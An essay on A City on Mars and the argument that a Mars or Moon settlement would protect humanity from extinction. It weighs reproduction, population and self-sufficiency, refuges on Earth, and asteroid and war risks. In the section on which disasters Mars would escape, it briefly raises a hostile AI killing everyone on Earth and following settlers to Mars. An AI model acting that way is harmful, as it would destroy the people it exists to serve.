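# A City on Mars and the argument that settling space protects humanity from extinction

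## The book and the argument it examines

*A City on Mars* (2023), by Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, is a popular-science book about whether people can live permanently beyond Earth and whether they should try. Most of it deals with practical obstacles such as radiation, childbirth, food and law. It also examines the claim that a city on another world would keep humanity alive if a catastrophe ended human life on Earth. This claim has attracted major funding and prominent supporters to space settlement. Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX and runs it with the aim of protecting humanity in this way, and the physicist Stephen Hawking held a similar view. The Weinersmiths accept that the claim may hold in the very long run, but deny that it gives anyone a reason to hurry.

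### How the book came about

Kelly Weinersmith is a biologist and an adjunct at Rice University, and Zach Weinersmith draws the webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (The Planetary Society, 2023). They are married, and both started out as space enthusiasts. Splice Today's *No Matter Where You Go* (2024) traces their collaboration back to *Soonish*, a 2017 book on emerging technologies whose two space chapters covered asteroid mining and cheap access to orbit.

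*A City on Mars* accepts that advances in rockets have made reaching orbit much cheaper. Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a long-form podcast, that reusable rockets did not exist when the couple began writing. SpaceX then started landing them, and the couple had to keep raising the number of landings in the chapter on access to orbit until the publisher took the manuscript. By Weinersmith's rough figures, the price of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $1 million in 1957 to about $10,000 around 1970, stayed there or rose a little for some forty years, then dropped by about three quarters in the decade before the interview. He considers this a real revolution and thinks that denying it borders on conspiracy theory.

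The couple planned a book on how to govern a space settlement, because cheap launches suggested that settlement might come soon. Governance turned out to depend on how space affects the body and what conditions are like in the places people might settle, so they broadened their research, which took the two of them four or five years. About two years in, they began to doubt much of what advocates were saying in public, and their growing doubts eventually changed the book's thesis. For a while they had no thesis, only a long file of bad news, and their editor insisted that they make a point. Once they had one, they cut about 30 per cent of the text. They began calling themselves "space bastards", a term Weinersmith prefers to "space humanists", which some people with the same outlook use.

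The Weinersmiths changed their minds mostly because of biology and daily life. In the book's introduction, which Space.com printed as *Book excerpt: 'A City on Mars'*, they write that the case for settlement looks solid when people discuss rocket sizes or whether Mars has water and carbon, but much weaker when they discuss having babies. Plans for settlements often assume that a population will grow naturally, but nobody knows whether it can. Only five NASA astronauts, two of them women, had spent nine months in space without a break, and no human fetus had developed there. The Weinersmiths expect that working out safe procedures for a full generation, from birth to parenthood, would take decades even if unethical experiments on people began at once.

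The finished book roughly follows the order in which these troubles came up. It begins with human bodies and minds in space, then covers the places where people might live, the closed ecosystems that would have to feed settlers and clean their air, and space law. The part on what the authors call Plan B, a settlement that could survive the loss of Earth, comes late because its conclusions depend on everything before it.

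### The space-backup argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Even a war that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

The space-backup argument is that people should build a settlement off Earth because it would keep humanity alive if Earth were lost. Set out in steps, it has five premises:

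1. A catastrophe could end humanity on Earth.
2. A settlement off Earth would outlive Earth.
3. No cheaper measure protects humanity as well.
4. Building the settlement adds less danger than it removes.
5. The work must start now.

Very few people dispute that a catastrophe could end humanity. It is harder to say whether a settlement would outlive Earth, and distance alone doesn't ensure that it would. Settlers would be in trouble if supply ships stopped coming, even if Earth survived. Zach Weinersmith, speaking to 80,000 Hours, treated the death of Earth and the loss of contact with it as the same test of a settlement's ability to survive.

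A settlement that passed the test would be a backup, but that alone wouldn't make it a good use of money. Someone with a fixed sum to spend on human survival has to compare it with shelters on Earth, such as a deep bunker or an undersea town, and with work to prevent the catastrophe. Settling space might also create new dangers. Weinersmith asks what rules would govern people who send a million tonnes of asteroid metal towards Earth, the only planet where humans can live unprotected. A person could also accept every premise except the one about timing, and be content to wait a century or two.

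The book's first chapter also examines several other arguments for settlement. One holds that moving people and industry off Earth would spare the environment. The Weinersmiths reply that the world adds about 80 million people a year, so just keeping Earth's population level would mean launching and housing 220,000 volunteers every day. Another holds that space will make everyone rich. In *Astronauts all lie*, a conversation published by the investment firm Lux Capital, Zach Weinersmith calls the idea of making money by going to Mars "basically silly". The interviewer, Sam Arbesman, remarks that when the economic and moral arguments fail, people fall back on the need for a backup. As his remark suggests, the backup argument deserves separate treatment, because it depends only on the settlement surviving, whether or not it turns a profit or improves anyone's character.

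### Who makes it

Hawking lent the idea scientific prestige. The Common Reader's *When Worlds Collide, or Not*, an essay on the book, says he believed that settling space was key to the long-term survival of the species. The Weinersmiths' view of the long term is close to his.

Musk's version is more urgent and at times openly political. A review that Portside republished as *Colonizing Mars Is a Really, Really Terrible Idea* quotes a tweet in which Musk warned that the "woke mind virus", a hostile name for progressive politics, would destroy civilisation unless stopped, and that humanity would then never reach Mars. His warning is a form of the short-window argument that humanity must hurry to settle space because the period in which it can do so may close soon.

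SpaceX gives the fullest recent statement of the backup argument in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors filed on 1 June ahead of the company's stock-market listing. Under the heading "Why This Matters Now", SpaceX writes that living on a single planet exposes humanity to threats that are "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale", and that moving beyond Earth would "ensure species-level redundancy". It adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs."

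The passage covers the first two premises but not the next two. SpaceX compares living on two planets with living on one, but it does not compare either with a bunker or ask whether the expansion might create risks for the people left behind. Its argument for urgency concerns the electricity used by data centres for artificial intelligence, which it proposes to supply from sunlight in orbit. That may be a sound business reason to launch satellites soon, but it does not show that a backup of humanity must start soon.

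Musk also has a financial stake in settling Mars. Condon (2026), in *We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs*, reported from the prospectus that part of his pay depends on "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants". To collect the full award, Musk must also bring SpaceX's market value to $7.5 trillion.

### From Mars to the Moon

When the Weinersmiths wrote their introduction, Musk was promising to land people on Mars in 2029, with a possible city of a million people twenty or thirty years later. On 8 February 2026 he wrote on X that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon", which could take less than ten years, while a city on Mars could take more than twenty (Fox 5 New York, *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*, 2026). He still meant to begin on Mars within five to seven years,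 but put the Moon first because the "overriding priority is securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster" (Reuters, *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City*, 2026).

Not long before, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*, Musk had talked about sending five uncrewed Starships, SpaceX's largest rockets, to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028. Survival may not be the only motive for the switch. The Space Review pointed to a December 2025 White House order that calls for landing Americans on the Moon by 2028 and starting a permanent outpost there by 2030, and mentions Mars only in passing. SpaceX also has a NASA contract for a lunar lander and was already under pressure to speed up work on the lander. According to SpacePolicyOnline, it was unclear how much any of this influenced Musk.

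The switch to the Moon may well produce a city sooner, but that city would have a harder time surviving without Earth, which is the purpose of a backup. The Weinersmiths rank Mars as easily the most inviting place to settle and the Moon second, in part because the Moon has very little carbon, which every living thing needs. SpaceX says in its June filing that a presence on the Moon would serve as a "stepping stone" to a civilisation on Mars. The filing also describes a commercial role for the Moon in expanding computing for AI. SpaceX's capital expenditure in 2025 was already higher for AI than for rockets, with $12.7 billion going to its AI business, including xAI, which it has since absorbed, and $3.8 billion to the division that builds and flies the rockets.

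By July the timetable was more detailed but still unclear. In *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, a New York Post report, Zimmerman (2026) wrote that Musk aimed to send the first materials to the Moon and Mars before the end of 2026, followed by robots to prepare the ground for people. Zimmerman also gave timelines of within ten years for a Moon city and within seven for cargo to Mars, but the latter is hard to reconcile with a first shipment to Mars in 2026. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told the newspaper that robots would build the settlement before any humans arrived.

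SpaceX is more cautious when the law requires it to disclose risks. Wang (2026) reported for Reuters in April that the company had warned investors that its planned settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never become commercially viable. American securities law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission of failure. Still, by the end of May Starship had made twelve test flights but had not begun delivering payloads to orbit. SpaceX expected it to start in the second half of the year.

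Musk's newest proposal, made at the start of December 2026 on a programme by the American magazine Tablet, is to store a copy of human knowledge on the Moon and Mars. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) described archives carved in stone or a similarly durable material. Musk fears a new dark age in which people forget how to make modern technology, and gave western Europe after the fall of Rome as an example. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) objected that this simplifies the history, since crafts and engineering kept developing elsewhere in Europe and beyond. It added that Musk had not explained how later generations would access the archives. In the same interview, Musk named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats that could destroy humanity, according to Kommersant's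 *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026).

A settlement is meant to protect against extinction, but an archive can't, because someone has to be left to read it. An archive might help survivors recover from a collapse, but if they had forgotten how to build rockets, they could not fetch a library from the Moon. Unless the archive or a settlement could transmit the contents to Earth, a copy in a mountain on Earth would serve them better.

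### The verdict of the first chapter

The Weinersmiths address the backup argument at the start of their first chapter, as the first item under the heading "Bad Arguments for Space Settlement". There they reject only the claim that space will save humanity from "near-term calamity" by providing a new home. They call the broader idea, that humanity would be harder to wipe out if it lived on several planets, "plausible over the very long term".

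Against the near-term claim, A City on Mars argues that a disaster on Earth gives people a reason to be on Mars only if it leaves Earth worse than Mars, and that Mars is too hostile for any single disaster to do that. The book rules out global warming, nuclear war and overpopulation, and "probably" even an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which is the example SpaceX gave its investors. In the book's words, "Staying alive on Earth requires fire and a pointy stick", whereas staying alive in space takes equipment that people can barely manufacture on Earth. A settlement that could make all of this equipment itself might need millions of people, and the book predicts no such settlement any time soon.

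*A City on Mars* argues that there is "a decent case for a Plan B reserve of humanity off-world" but not "a good case for trying to do it fast". Its formal verdict on the near-term claim is "Nah." It rejects the short-window argument on the grounds that the present age of spaceflight, golden or not, cannot deliver an independent Martian economy.

Zach Weinersmith expressed the same view to 80,000 Hours in terms of a budget. He said that someone free to allocate money however they liked to get humanity through the next century should spend "probably zero" on settling space, and that anyone who simply wants a pocket of people to survive should dig a hole or put a city underwater. Because this claim covers only the next century, it is compatible with the wait-and-go-big approach proposed in *A City on Mars*, which is to do the research first and settle space later, quickly and with many people.

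Readers often come away with the cruder view that settlement is impossible or would always be wrong. Portside's headline about a "really, really terrible idea" gives that impression. Reactor's *Radioactive Wastelands and Also Legal Wrangling* is closer to the text when it calls the book a takedown that eventually reaches real long-term possibilities. The authors bear some of the blame for the misreading, since they call themselves space bastards and write that "space sucks". The difference affects what counts as a reply. Showing that a city on Mars is physically possible does not answer their argument, because they have never denied it. An opponent would have to show that a settlement begun now could support itself without Earth soon enough to matter, or that waiting would mean losing the chance to build one.

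The chapter puts no date on "the very long term", but it argues that anyone who wants a Mars settlement that can survive the death of Earth should first make sure Earth stays alive for a very long time. Until the settlement could replace its own people and machines, it would depend on Earth, the planet it was meant to back up, to supply them.

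## Could a settlement survive the loss of Earth, and how soon?

To survive the loss of Earth, a settlement would have to meet three conditions. Its people would have to raise healthy children who could later have children themselves. It would need enough people to avoid ruinous inbreeding. It would also need autarky, meaning it could make everything its people need to live. Estimates of the population required run to thousands for avoiding inbreeding and to millions or more for autarky, but no population size would guarantee that children grew up healthy.

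### Reproduction

Almost everything doctors know about living in space comes from adults on space stations, who are in free fall and so feel no weight. Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that bones such as the hips lose about 1 per cent of their density each month in orbit, even with hard exercise six days a week. Astronauts also lose muscle and tend to come home with worse eyesight. As of 2024, nobody had spent more than 437 days in space at a stretch, while a Mars mission would take two to three years.

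Gravity on Mars is about two-fifths of Earth's, and on the Moon about one-sixth. That may be enough to prevent much of the harm weightlessness does to the body, and Weinersmith concedes that people on Mars might do fine in a weighted vest. But the Apollo crews spent far too little time on the Moon to show what partial gravity does over years.

Even less is known about children. A fetus already floats in fluid, so Weinersmith thinks a pregnancy might reach term in low gravity. He worries more about the years after birth, when bones, blood vessels and the brain are still developing. Martian soil also contains perchlorates, chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, and nobody knows what long exposure would do to a child.

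Researchers have sent quail eggs, rats, fish and geckos into orbit. Some experiments went well, while others ended in deformities or stillbirths. Bad results are hard to explain because weightlessness, radiation, stale air and the stress of launch all act at once. For example, early experiments suggested that female rats stop having estrous cycles in space, but the cycles returned when researchers waited longer, so stress was probably the cause. Weinersmith would start with a space-station module in which rats could breed for generations, and then work up to primates. More money would help only so much, because each generation has to mature before it can breed.

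The book's opponents mostly accept this part of it. Skran's *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (2024) endorses the call for research on gravity and reproduction. This long reply appeared in the journal of the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement. Skran would rather begin with rotating stations near Earth, where the spin presses people against the outer wall much as gravity would. Weinersmith agrees that such stations may be the only option if babies need full gravity, but says that needing them would make settlement even harder, because a typical design relies on a giant launcher on the Moon to throw building material into space.

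Another answer is to leave children until last. In *How To Industrialize Mars* (2018), Casey Handmer, a physicist who favours settlement, plans for a city of trained adults from Earth, because raising children takes labour and they cannot be born fast enough to double the population every two years. He is confident that reproduction will be easier to solve than industry. The plan makes sense while ships keep coming. But if Earth were lost before the city had raised a healthy generation, the settlers would have only a few decades to find out whether they could raise one.

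### Genetics

The minimum viable population is the smallest that can reproduce for many generations without ruinous inbreeding. After reviewing various estimates, the Weinersmiths put it at thousands or tens of thousands of people. Skran points out that all living humans may descend from a group of about 1,000. That would show that a small group can survive, but not that most would, because any groups that died out left no descendants to count.

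Skran also thinks immigration makes the problem nearly irrelevant, just as ships from England kept colonial Australia from becoming genetically isolated. His one exception is if civilisation on Earth is suddenly destroyed while the settlements are young, which is the case that matters for the space-backup argument.

Even so, genetics is probably the easiest condition to meet. Musk said in July 2026 that he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). He admitted that the number was rather outrageous, given that only a dozen or so people had ever been there. A base of that size could meet the genetic condition and still be far from able to supply itself.

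### Autarky

Growing food is only a small part of self-sufficiency. In a talk with the same title as his book, *How to Industrialize Mars* (2018), Handmer uses the example of *The Martian*, a novel about a stranded astronaut who grows potatoes. Without rescue, he would eventually die however many potatoes he had, because his oxygen generator and water recycler came from Earth and would wear out. Handmer thinks a thousand skilled people on Mars could probably make any single item they needed, but could not replace all their equipment as fast as it broke.

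To estimate how many people it would take, Handmer looked for countries that can build nearly all advanced machines themselves, including aircraft, rockets and computers. He found only a handful, and the smallest, South Korea, has 51 million people and depends on its neighbours. He concluded that a complete industrial economy takes hundreds of millions of people on Earth, where the air is breathable. With much more automation, he hopes that a million people could run one on Mars after 50 to 100 years of transport and building. Handmer admits in the book that this figure involves "some hand waving", but suggests that better technology might later reduce it to tens of thousands or fewer.

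According to Skran, the Weinersmiths collected estimates of the population a settlement would need to survive without Earth that run from 100,000 to a billion, including Musk's estimate of a million. Zach Weinersmith attributes the lowest to Handmer and calls it very optimistic because it assumes big advances in AI and robotics. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, so the range is too wide to serve as a forecast. Much of the spread probably comes from different assumptions about how much work machines would do.

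Some estimates are much smaller. Gough (2020), in *Study finds the minimum number of Martian settlers for survival is 110*, reported a figure of 110, which is below even the usual genetic estimates. Universe Today's *What's the Bare Minimum Number of People for a Mars Habitat* described a model that produced a minimum of 22, assuming at least occasional contact with Earth. When the magazine asked about a settlement with no contact, Berea, one of the researchers, replied, "I don't think something like this can exist."

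The Weinersmiths compare a Plan B settlement with North Korea, which has about 26 million people, and Cuba, which has about 11 million. These may be the most self-sufficient countries on Earth, and life in them is hard, so the Weinersmiths infer that living comfortably without trade takes more people. Skran replies that both are inefficient communist states, and that their politics may hold them back more than their size. That is a fair objection, but politics doesn't explain why small, well-run countries also depend on imports. Handmer thinks that Iceland, with 350,000 people, would fall back to an eighteenth-century standard of living within a few years if trade stopped. Unlike Icelanders, people on Mars could not survive at that standard. But Iceland has never had a reason to try to be self-sufficient, so no country clearly shows how many people self-sufficiency requires.

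A settlement might stay dependent on Earth for microchips even if it grew large. Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that making the most advanced chips takes a globalised economy of billions of people and huge amounts of water. Chips are also so light that one rocket with a 50-tonne cargo could carry an enormous number of them, so settlers would have almost no reason to make their own instead of importing them. Cheaper rockets would make importing even more attractive. The progress that makes a settlement possible could therefore also delay its independence, unless someone paid for factories that would lose money every year that Earth survived.

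Skran questions whether a settlement needs the best chips. A small plant can make integrated circuits with 1970s technology, and he expects a robust settlement to rely on older machines that are easier to maintain, with mechanical controls for vital systems. This is a good reply to the claim about advanced chips. But he also hopes robots and AI will reduce the number of people a settlement needs, and 1970s circuits could not run modern AI. A settlement would therefore need either more workers or a supply of modern chips, from its own industry or from a stockpile that would eventually run out.

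### Biosphere 2

Settlers would also have to grow their food and renew their air and water in sealed buildings. The largest test so far was Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the early 1990s. Oxygen ran so low that the crew had trouble climbing stairs, and the organisers had to pipe more in. Mildew destroyed the bean crop. The women lost about 10 per cent of their body weight and the men about 18 per cent, although the crew spent most of their time, six days a week, producing and processing food. Weinersmith still thinks it more or less worked, and that a second run could have avoided many of the mistakes. A second crew did go in, but financial and organisational trouble ended that run early.

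Biosphere 2 covered 3.14 acres, or about 0.39 acres per person. At that rate, a million people would need about 390,000 acres (nearly 1,600 square kilometres), about twice the area of Singapore.

That figure could be far too high or far too low. Only about half an acre of Biosphere 2 was set aside for intensive farming. Scaling up that farmland alone gives about 250 square kilometres for a million people, although the crew went hungry on it and had begun planting crops in the other habitats by the end. On the other hand, Mars gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth, and Handmer thinks each settler might need about an acre of crops, or some 4,000 square kilometres for a million people. Size may also change how well the system works. A large greenhouse has more air and water to absorb a sudden change, but pests and crop diseases also have more room to spread. Biosphere 2 also drew its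 electricity from outside, while settlers would have to build and run their own power plant.

Smithsonian magazine's *What Will Humans Eat on Mars?* describes a model by the planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt in which a settlement of a million people becomes self-sufficient over 100 years. Such a model can be used to check the arithmetic, but not whether a sealed ecosystem will stay healthy for decades. Recent experiments with sealed ecosystems have involved only two or three people at a time.

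### AI and robots

Machines could change these estimates more than anything else. Starlust's *This U.S. startup has an ambitious plan to build a Martian city* reports that Cosmic Robotics believes its systems would let a Martian city support itself with about 10,000 people instead of more than a million. The company has an interest in saying so, but its figure is within the range that Handmer thought possible in the long run.

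By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies were testing humanoid robots in car factories. A Martian city would need robots that could also mine and refine ore and repair one another, outdoors and without spare parts from Earth. Handmer argued in 2018 that a fully automated city would amount to a factory that can copy itself, which he regarded as science fiction.

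Zach Weinersmith admits that AI could overturn the book's forecasts, and told 80,000 Hours that he could not predict even its next five years. But he doubts that AI would justify hurrying to settle Mars. If Mars becomes feasible once every settler has the equivalent of "100 robot butlers", people on Earth will have them too. Moving to Mars would then be "the aesthetic choice of an advanced humanity", and anyone who wants that future should first make sure that humanity survives long enough to reach it.

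His answer addresses whether people would need to go to Mars, not whether a settlement there could survive. If robots did cut the necessary population to 10,000, a settlement could become self-sufficient much sooner than the Weinersmiths expect, and the case against it would have to rest on cost and danger. AI might also find a drug that stops bone loss, but it could not make children grow up faster, so a trial of a full human generation on Mars would still take about twenty years.

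### The short-window argument

Even if autarky is a long way off, it might be wise to start now. Handmer warns that settling Mars "may not be possible forever". Skran suggests several things that could end the opportunity: a nuclear war, a disease, a political movement against economic growth, or virtual worlds so pleasant that people lose interest in real ones. He thinks humanity should push as hard as it can because nobody knows how long the opportunity will last.

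Weinersmith and Weinersmith write that "There is no urgent need to settle space." If an independent Martian economy can't be built in the present age, hurrying offers no protection, even if the opportunity to settle space really is brief. Skran thinks they underestimate future progress, and predicts that another fifty years of it could make reaching space as easy as flying to Australia. But the two sides disagree less about timing than they appear to, because Skran also expects a self-supporting civilisation in space to take centuries and doubts that a city of a million people on Mars would be enough.

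They differ more over what to do in the meantime. The Weinersmiths would wait and go big, doing research first and settling rapidly later. Given a budget like NASA's, they would study reproduction, build and test sealed ecosystems, and combine the two in a trial on the Moon. They would also work on space law. They assume that rockets will keep improving anyway, because satellites make money.

Skran compares this to having fifty years to deal with climate change and doing nothing for the first forty. The comparison is unfair, since the research would start at once. His better objection is that engineers learn things from machines in daily use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. He would build dozens of early settlements near Earth, where supply ships could reach them easily, long before anyone had perfected a sealed ecosystem.

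Handmer wants to settle Mars soon, but his work also gives a reason to settle it on a large scale. He describes a dangerous period of one to three decades in which a city is too large to evacuate and too small to survive alone. The faster the city grows, the sooner this period ends. A settlement of 100 people that doubled every 26 months, when Earth and Mars line up for the journey, would pass a million in about 29 years, not the roughly 40 that Handmer calculates. Few human projects have grown that fast for that long, but research done beforehand might make the pace easier to sustain.

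Skran sets out the case for pushing now in a table, which compares the two policies for windows of different lengths:

| Length of the window | Push for settlement now | Settle space slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Too short for any settlement | Extinction | Extinction |
| Long enough only with a push | Survival | Extinction |
| Very long | Survival | Survival |

If the table is right, pushing is never worse than going slowly, and in the middle row it saves the species. But the table gives no probability for the middle row and leaves out the cost of pushing. It also assumes that the choice doesn't affect the length of the window, although spending money on preventing disasters instead might lengthen it. A closed window need not mean extinction, since Skran himself says that people who gave up on growth might live on Earth for a very long time. The table also has no column for wait-and-go-big, which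 could finish as early as a push if the research sped up the building enough.

Skran also estimates the risk of delay, supposing a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, which he considers optimistic. He says that waiting 500 years before starting would carry a 50 per cent risk. The correct figure is about 39 per cent. Adding 500 yearly risks of 0.1 per cent gives 50 per cent, but each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives 0.999 to the power of 500, or about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500 years.

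Even with the correction, a long delay substantially raises the risk that humanity goes extinct before a settlement is finished. Suppose that a settlement takes 200 years to build, the longer of the horizons that Skran mentions. The risk is about 18 per cent if work starts now and about 50 per cent if it starts in 500 years.

The 500-year figure is Skran's, however, chosen as a generous allowance for ending war and terrorism. The 80,000 Hours interviewer summed up wait-and-go-big as about a century of preparation. A century of research followed by 200 years of building would carry a risk of about 26 per cent. If the research cut the building time to a century, the total would still be 200 years and the delay would add no risk.

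All these figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant, that the settlement gives no protection until it is finished and then gives complete protection, and that building it adds no danger. Changing the first assumption can reverse the result. If people used the extra century to halve the yearly risk, and the reduction took effect from the start, the risk over 300 years would be about 14 per cent, lower than the 18 per cent for starting at once. Of the three assumptions, the Weinersmiths most dispute that building the settlement adds no danger.

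## Would a settlement lower the total risk of extinction?

The Weinersmiths take existential risk seriously, so part of their objection to the space-backup argument is about money. Zach Weinersmith puts the share of money that should go to settling space at "probably zero", and he told Lux Capital that the next dollar would almost certainly do more good spent on limiting climate change than on a Mars plan. Musk said that less than 1 per cent of the economy should go towards making life multiplanetary, according to Esquire Middle East. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, more than ten times NASA's budget.

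In Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gives two reasons to spend some money on space. Most preventive measures work against only one kind of disaster, while a settlement might help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Money for space technology also tends to come from different budgets, because people want the technology for science and business anyway. Weinersmith's "probably zero" leaves out this second reason because it applies to a spender who controls all the money. Sandberg still finds it unclear whether space is the best use of the money, and he notes that refuges on Earth would cost much less than settling Mars.

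In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb cites Nick Beckstead's doubts about how much refuges would help, and argues that distance alone lets Mars protect against more threats than a refuge on Earth. But a Mars settlement is itself a refuge, so some doubts about refuges apply to it as well. If a bunker adds little because plenty of people would survive outside it, a city on Mars adds little for the same reason. Mars does better than a bunker only if a disaster kills everyone on Earth, including the people in shelters, and spares Mars.

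### Which disasters would Mars escape?

A Mars settlement would survive an asteroid impact on Earth, but large impacts are very rare. Weinersmith estimates that one on the scale that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once every ten to fifty million years, and Sandberg thinks all natural risks combined are at most about one in a million per year. Weinersmith expects his cheaper alternatives, a bunker or an undersea city, to survive the impact too. Gottlieb imagines bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, which would make it harder to choose between a bunker and a settlement, but a bunker would only need to last the years or decades until the dust settled. Space agencies can also find dangerous asteroids and push them off course without a settlement.

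Nuclear war is a better argument for settling Mars, because a war on Earth would not necessarily spread there. Musk argued in 2018 that a Mars base would be more likely than a Moon base to survive a world war, because it is farther away. By that reasoning, his switch to the Moon gives up some of the protection.

But a nuclear war probably would not kill everyone on Earth. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the collapse of civilisation before she interviewed Weinersmith, told 80,000 Hours that she found it hard to construct a plausible story in which nuclear winter, the cold and famine after a large nuclear war, led to extinction. In one of her worst cases, a war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99 per cent of people, leaving about 800,000. That is nearly as many as Musk wants on Mars, and unlike settlers there, the survivors could breathe the air. Skran is more pessimistic and describes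 a nuclear winter that starves everyone within five years. Even then, a refuge on Earth with enough food might protect people as well as a settlement on Mars.

Climate change is the weakest reason to settle Mars, since Weinersmith thinks Mars would be far worse than Earth even if the southern hemisphere became uninhabitable. He adds that rockets pollute and will for a long time, although advocates promise clean fuel.

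Mars has its clearest advantage in a pandemic. Sandberg calls spacecraft natural quarantines because most infections would become apparent during a journey of several months. Skran would add a quarantine on arrival and build settlements in sections that can be sealed off from one another, though he admits that a disease with a long incubation period could still get through. A refuge on Earth could also keep a disease out, but only if its people were already inside when the outbreak began. A permanently occupied bunker or undersea town would meet that condition and cost far less than a city on Mars. However, an attacker could reach it more easily, and Sandberg worries most about human-made threats because people can design them to get around precautions.

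Hostile AI is different because it might follow people to Mars. Weinersmith told Lux Capital that once AI has murdered everyone on Earth, "they can go for Mars too". Protothema's *Elon Musk* (2018), however, reported a talk in which Musk presented Mars as a safety net against several dangers, above all runaway AI. According to Gizmodo, drawing on a New York Times report, Musk had already heard the objection in 2012 from Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who told him the Mars plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk reportedly had no answer, and soon afterwards invested in DeepMind.

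Sandberg also expects a malevolent AI to attack both worlds, but thinks that spreading out would give people more time to respond. Extra time helps only if the settlers have a way to stop the attack. A settlement small enough to build soon would also rely on AI and robots for most of its work, so the threat might be there from the beginning. A bunker would probably be no safer. Money for a settlement or bunker would do more to reduce this danger if it were spent on preventing a hostile AI.

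Gottlieb also argues for settling Mars even if it protects people poorly, because it could serve as a fuel depot on the way to somewhere safer. He compares settlement to health insurance, which people buy before they fall ill. But he is mainly answering the philosopher Ian Stoner, who would leave Mars untouched for science. Even if survival matters more than preserving Mars, settling it may not be the best way to survive. Gottlieb accepts that a full defence would have to compare settlement with work such as reducing nuclear stockpiles and limiting climate change.

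### Deudney's argument

The Weinersmiths take much of their argument that settling space adds danger from *Dark Skies* (2020), by Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. According to Skran's summary, Deudney argues that a colony large enough to insure humanity against catastrophe would probably be politically independent. The solar system would then contain several powers with no government above them, and distance and very different ways of life would make it hard to create one. These powers would routinely move asteroids and could turn them into weapons.

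Deudney adds that limits agreed on Earth for AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering might not hold in the colonies. Settlers might alter themselves until they became separate and hostile species. Earth might respond to the threat by uniting under an authoritarian government.

Skran replies that trade would tie the settlements together and that independence is centuries away. By then, he says, humanity will have learned to control these technologies or been wiped out by them. Settlers would have as much reason as anyone to fear a rogue AI, and he would make a short list of bans a condition of founding a settlement. This answers some of Deudney's worries about technology, but the bans may be hard to enforce once a colony no longer needs Earth.

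Skran himself describes one route to war. Settlements grow rich under heavy taxes from Earth and demand better treatment, and Earth launches a surprise attack while it is still stronger. He thinks property rights and light government would prevent this. They might, but a colony can serve as a backup only if it can survive without Earth's supplies, and that self-sufficiency would remove one of the main restraints on both sides. A colony that depends on those supplies can't fight Earth without endangering its own survival.

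### Heavy objects and asteroid weapons

A moving object can do damage without explosives because of its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 3 kilometres per second, a kilogram carries 4.5 megajoules, slightly more than the 4.2 megajoules in a kilogram of TNT. In low Earth orbit, at nearly 8 kilometres per second, it carries about 30 megajoules, or seven times as much as the TNT. Weinersmith uses this calculation to argue that existential risk rises if every country, along with many companies and rich individuals, controls millions of tonnes of material in space. He thinks faster rockets would not help, because they would move dangerous objects faster too.

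A million tonnes moving at orbital speed carries about as much energy as 7 megatons of TNT, comparable to a large hydrogen bomb. That could destroy a city, but it would not cause human extinction. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released millions of times more energy. Threatening everyone would require diverting an asteroid kilometres across, whether deliberately or by accident.

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and longtime advocate of settling Mars, thinks no military would want to use asteroids as weapons. In *Why We Should Settle Mars*, a review of *A City on Mars* in Quillette, he writes that armed forces look for precision, readiness, security and stealth. A diverted asteroid would take decades to arrive, and astronomers could see it years ahead. Meanwhile, the target country could destroy the attacker with missiles that take minutes to launch. The attacker couldn't be sure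 of hitting the enemy's country rather than its own, and if anyone could aim that well, the enemy could send a mission to push the asteroid back at the attacker. Skran agrees, citing a 2002 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that found asteroids not especially useful compared with other weapons.

This argument is strong when countries on Earth are attacking each other. It is weaker when the attacker is on Mars and would not have to worry about hitting the wrong country, and it doesn't apply to an accident or to a group that wants to kill everyone. In each of those cases, the asteroid would still be slow and visible, so people on Earth would have years to deflect it if they had kept the means to do so.

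### War between planets

Weinersmith does not expect a war between planets soon, because Earth could easily defeat any early settlement. A single weapon that disabled the settlement's electronics would leave its people without air. He worries about a later time, when Mars has an advanced civilisation. On Earth, countries rarely use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons partly because of blowback, since fallout, gas and disease can spread to the attacker's own people or allies. Between planets, the only blowback would be "the anger of your opponent".

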